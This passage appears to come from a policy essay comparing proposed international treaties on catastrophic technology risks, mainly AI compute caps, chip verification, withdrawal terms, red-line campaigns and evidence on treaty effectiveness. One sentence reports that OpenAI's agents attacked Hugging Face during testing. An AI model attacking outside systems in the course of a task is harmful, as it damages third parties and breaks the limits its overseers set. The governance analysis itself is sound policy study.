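4. If a party refuses to act, the others may take all necessary lawful action to compel it.

The panel could apply these duties to a danger that nobody had thought of when governments signed the treaty. But this flexibility makes the duties vague. A government that had to "counter" the risk from AI would not know whether to inspect data centres, ban large training runs or publish guidance. Kohler's definition is also too narrow for Wilson and Baum's purpose, because an engineered virus that could kill a third of humanity might not qualify.

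Kohler admits that the last two steps conflict with existing international law, so he wants governments to add a sanction clause to their treaties on other subjects, such as trade. The clause would let them suspend their obligations to any party that failed to act against an urgent risk. One advantage is that a large economy could start inserting the clause on its own, without a new organisation. However, the clause would be hardest to use against another large economy.

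### Three treaties for AI

AI treaties can be more specific because they can use a number as the trigger. Most use the amount of computing needed to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a short treaty based on this idea. Scholefield and colleagues' 2025 proposal, which includes a network of safety institutes, would let developers pass the threshold if auditors find the risk acceptable. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

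| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Verifier | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Experts find reasonable grounds for concern | Apply the experts' restrictions | International inspectors | Fines, court orders, liability for governments |
| Kohler | A panel declares a risk urgent | Counter it at home or ask for help | Not specified | Pressure from other parties, suspension of other treaties |
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP for regulation, 10²⁴ for a ban | Regulate or prohibit the model | Governments report their own hardware; an agency may follow | None fixed; suspected cases go to the Security Council |
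| Scholefield and colleagues | A set amount of training compute | Pass audits of the model, security and management | Network of AI safety institutes | A pause in development |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP for approval, 10²⁴ for a ban; any cluster above 16 leading chips | Stop large training runs, put chips under monitoring, end some research | A joint technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Loss of access to chips, economic sanctions, then stronger measures |

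Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Most were lower than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the Act treats a model as a systemic risk.

Small differences in drafting can change what a treaty covers and how hard it is to enforce. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, but developers often train with shorter, less precise numbers, so a company could argue that much of its training did not count. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Miotti's draft also bans possessing any model above the limit. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about four and five times the limit, and anyone could download either model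 in 2025, so governments would have to track down every copy. Scher and colleagues would limit new training and let people keep using existing models, which is much more practical.

Their limit of 16 chips is an attempt to make secret training too slow. The chip they use as a yardstick, Nvidia's H100, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. The time that 16 of them would need to reach the ban is

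10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 990 × 10¹²) ≈ 63 million seconds

or about two years. At half the chips' top speed it would take four. An unmonitored cluster of this size therefore could not easily break the ban. But it could reach 10²² FLOP in one or two weeks, so the rule on getting approval for medium-sized runs would depend heavily on honesty and informants.

The ban would also weaken if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After four years it would be 81 times lower, and the same 16 chips, at half speed, could match a run at today's limit in about 18 days. They would therefore restrict research, which is the part of the draft that scientists would probably resist most. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview them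 and protect them as whistleblowers.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check such rules but leaves open what research the rules should cover. That question is hard because a method that makes it cheaper to train a medical model may do the same for a dangerous one. The draft treaty addresses it by listing approved techniques for training runs above 10²² FLOP.

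Finding hidden chips may be harder than controlling known ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and locating chips that owners have hidden. They compared eight proposals, including Scher and colleagues', and found that most attention had gone to monitored chips. They expect efforts to locate hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for dangerous models falls.

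Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than ten megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. That is over 600 times the size of the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI located just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to specific companies. Intelligence agencies should do better, but they would have to find a few racks in an ordinary building.

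### Who decides, and who can leave

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each would have a veto. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is faster than the amendment procedure in any treaty governments have adopted. It also means most countries would join an agreement that two governments could change without them.

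Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there was no political will for such a treaty in 2025, and President Trump's speeches in November 2026 suggest there is still none in Washington. Scher and colleagues describe stages that would begin with transparency and confidence-building. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for stopping the development of superhuman AI. The document calls the treaty text an illustration and says that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

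*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book argues much more fully that superintelligence would be catastrophic than that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments need one now. Scher and colleagues have a good answer on timing. If governments wait until someone has trained a dangerous model, they will have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, and more chips will have spread by then. It is less clear whether a treaty would work better than strict national laws in a few countries. They reply that a country stopping alone would soon lose its lead to a less cautious one.

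Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, takes the opposing view and prefers continuous cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies. That would be quicker to arrange and easier to adapt, but no one would have the authority to stop a developer that ignored everyone else.

A treaty also has to deal with governments that want to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals, as perhaps the closest model. START had a 15-year term that could be extended by five years at a time, and it let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Six months is a reasonable warning for missiles, which take years to build, but a country with large data centres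 might train a dangerous model within months of leaving. An AI treaty would therefore need a longer notice period, with inspectors staying throughout.

Another possible sanction is to deny developers access to markets. Commbox's *The Essential Convergence* describes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, under which importing countries would set safety conditions for developers to meet before selling there. Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are among the countries whose buying power or investment could give them influence. Greminger (2026) welcomed a report on the compact by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, at its launch in July. Countries could use this sanction without American or Chinese consent. However, it would do little to restrain a company that keeps a model for its own use. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during testing,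 before there was anything to sell.

### The campaign for red lines

On 22 September 2025, the journalist Maria Ressa told a UN meeting in New York about the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a new campaign for "do-not-cross" limits on AI. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree on prohibitions, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, ten Nobel laureates, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

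With less than four weeks to go, governments appear not to have reached any such agreement. The capability thresholds in the September 2026 leaders' call would trigger a meeting but prohibit nothing. The Paris declaration sets no hard limits either. The closest thing to a red line is the reported understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should take part in military decisions, but nobody has published a binding text.

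Fifteen months was not a realistic schedule for a treaty. Governments negotiated the two nuclear accident conventions faster, but only after Chernobyl and with an agency ready to draft them. Governments could still have issued a joint declaration in fifteen months. The campaign may have helped to put the subject on leaders' agendas, though its influence would be hard to separate from that of the summer's AI incidents.

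The call also left the limits vague. It warned of engineered pandemics, mass disinformation and loss of control, and the organisers separately listed possible red lines, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Critics replied that the examples looked like ordinary targets for regulation. Some dangers suit a simple ban. For example, a government can ban the use of AI to develop a biological weapon, and a court can decide whether someone broke the ban. But loss of control is an outcome, so a treaty would have to specify which test a model must pass beforehand.

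The treaty would also have to specify who must prove what about a model's safety. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two proposals. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want developers to supply evidence that a model is safe. Requiring evidence of danger would probably stop very few models, while requiring evidence of safety could stop nearly all of the advanced ones, because, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. Requiring evidence of safety still seems right for a danger that could kill millions, but governments should expect companies to fight it.

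### One treaty or several

Wilson's best new argument for a single treaty is that the technologies are merging. He imagined AI inventing new uses of bioengineering, and the UN's panel has since reported that AI makes engineered pathogens easier to produce. If AI and bioengineering had separate treaties, the people responsible for each might assume that the other covered a project using both. Countries could also add a new technology to a single treaty without negotiating another from scratch, and the public would have one place to debate all the technologies.

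*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* identifies four features that emerging technologies often share: great uncertainty at the start, constant change, the possibility of extreme outcomes, and people changing their behaviour in response to the rules. It recommends regulation that adapts as evidence comes in. These features are a good reason for common procedures, such as regular reviews and emergency reporting, though different technologies may need different limits and inspections.

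The UN is already negotiating one very general treaty, and the early signs are discouraging. According to the European Commission, the General Assembly decided in December 2024 to conclude, before the end of 2027, a convention on protecting people in disasters. Japan proposed that states "should" try to limit disaster risks, but only "to the extent possible", so a government could do almost nothing and still comply. Narrow treaties can be weak too. Rhodes and Kemp found that institutions for single hazards, such as climate change and nuclear weapons, often lack clear means of enforcement.

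The strongest practical reason for separate treaties is that each technology would need a different kind of verification. Inspectors checking AI development would count chips and measure how data centres use them. Those checking for engineered pathogens would need access to laboratories, records of DNA orders, and biologists who can tell vaccine research from weapons work. Large-scale solar geoengineering would take place in the open air, where other governments could watch for it. A single inspectorate could employ all these people, but their work would overlap little.

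Bundling can also multiply a treaty's opponents. Suppose 190 governments are negotiating on four technologies, and 35 object to the rules for each. A combined treaty would have 35 opponents if the same governments objected every time, but 140 if they were all different, enough to defeat rules that would have passed easily as four separate treaties. Real objections would overlap to some extent. A combined treaty does allow trades, such as accepting limits on AI in return for help with vaccines, but the pandemic talks show how long it can take to settle even one such bargain.

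The treaty could be a framework convention that sets shared procedures, followed by protocols that set the limits. The framework would establish an expert panel, a system for reporting incidents and a way to add technologies. Each protocol would have its own trigger, inspectors and date of entry into force. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) compares this approach with separate treaties for AI, and *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and Clare, 2024) applies it. The latter's plan would allow only an international laboratory to develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk, and would ban development above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

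Governments can join a framework treaty and ignore its protocols. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons partly prevents this by requiring each state to accept at least two protocols when it joins. Its protocol on blinding lasers restricted a weapon before armies had used it widely. A technology framework could require each party to accept at least one protocol, and negotiators could have the pathogen protocol ready when the framework opened for signature. Countries that build frontier AI might then accept the pathogen protocol and stay out of the one on AI, but that would still be a gain.

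Scher and colleagues also expect that in practice several agreements would replace their single draft, just as several agreements cover nuclear weapons. On balance, separate protocols under a light framework look better than one comprehensive treaty. If negotiations on the framework became slow, it would make sense to drop it and start with the protocol that had the most support.

### The record of past treaties

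All these plans assume that treaties change what governments do. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) tested this by gathering 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and statistically combining the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not.

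Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to make treaties more effective outside trade and finance. This finding weakens the case for Miotti's draft, which leaves its enforcement agency to later talks, and for any framework that stops at reporting and consultation. It somewhat supports the approach of Scher and colleagues, who plan for sanctions from the start.

Governments follow trade treaties largely because they want the trade. The finding on trade therefore does not show that threatening to withdraw trade, such as by closing markets to unsafe AI, would make a country give up a powerful technology.

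There are also good reasons not to apply the results too directly to catastrophic risk. Researchers can measure whether a treaty reduced pollution by comparing members with non-members, or the years before and after joining, but they cannot observe whether a treaty prevented human extinction. A pathogen treaty might work perfectly for 50 years with no visible effect, and a useless one could have the same record by luck. Non-members would also be no use as a comparison group, because an extinction-level accident anywhere would harm every country.

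Enforcement may look more effective than it is, too. Governments are probably more willing to accept penalties when they already intend to comply, so some treaties with enforcement might have done well without it. Researchers could learn more from short-term outcomes, such as how many laboratories pass inspection, how quickly governments report incidents, and how many chips inspectors can account for. Each would show within a few years whether governments were keeping their promises, though not how likely a catastrophe is.
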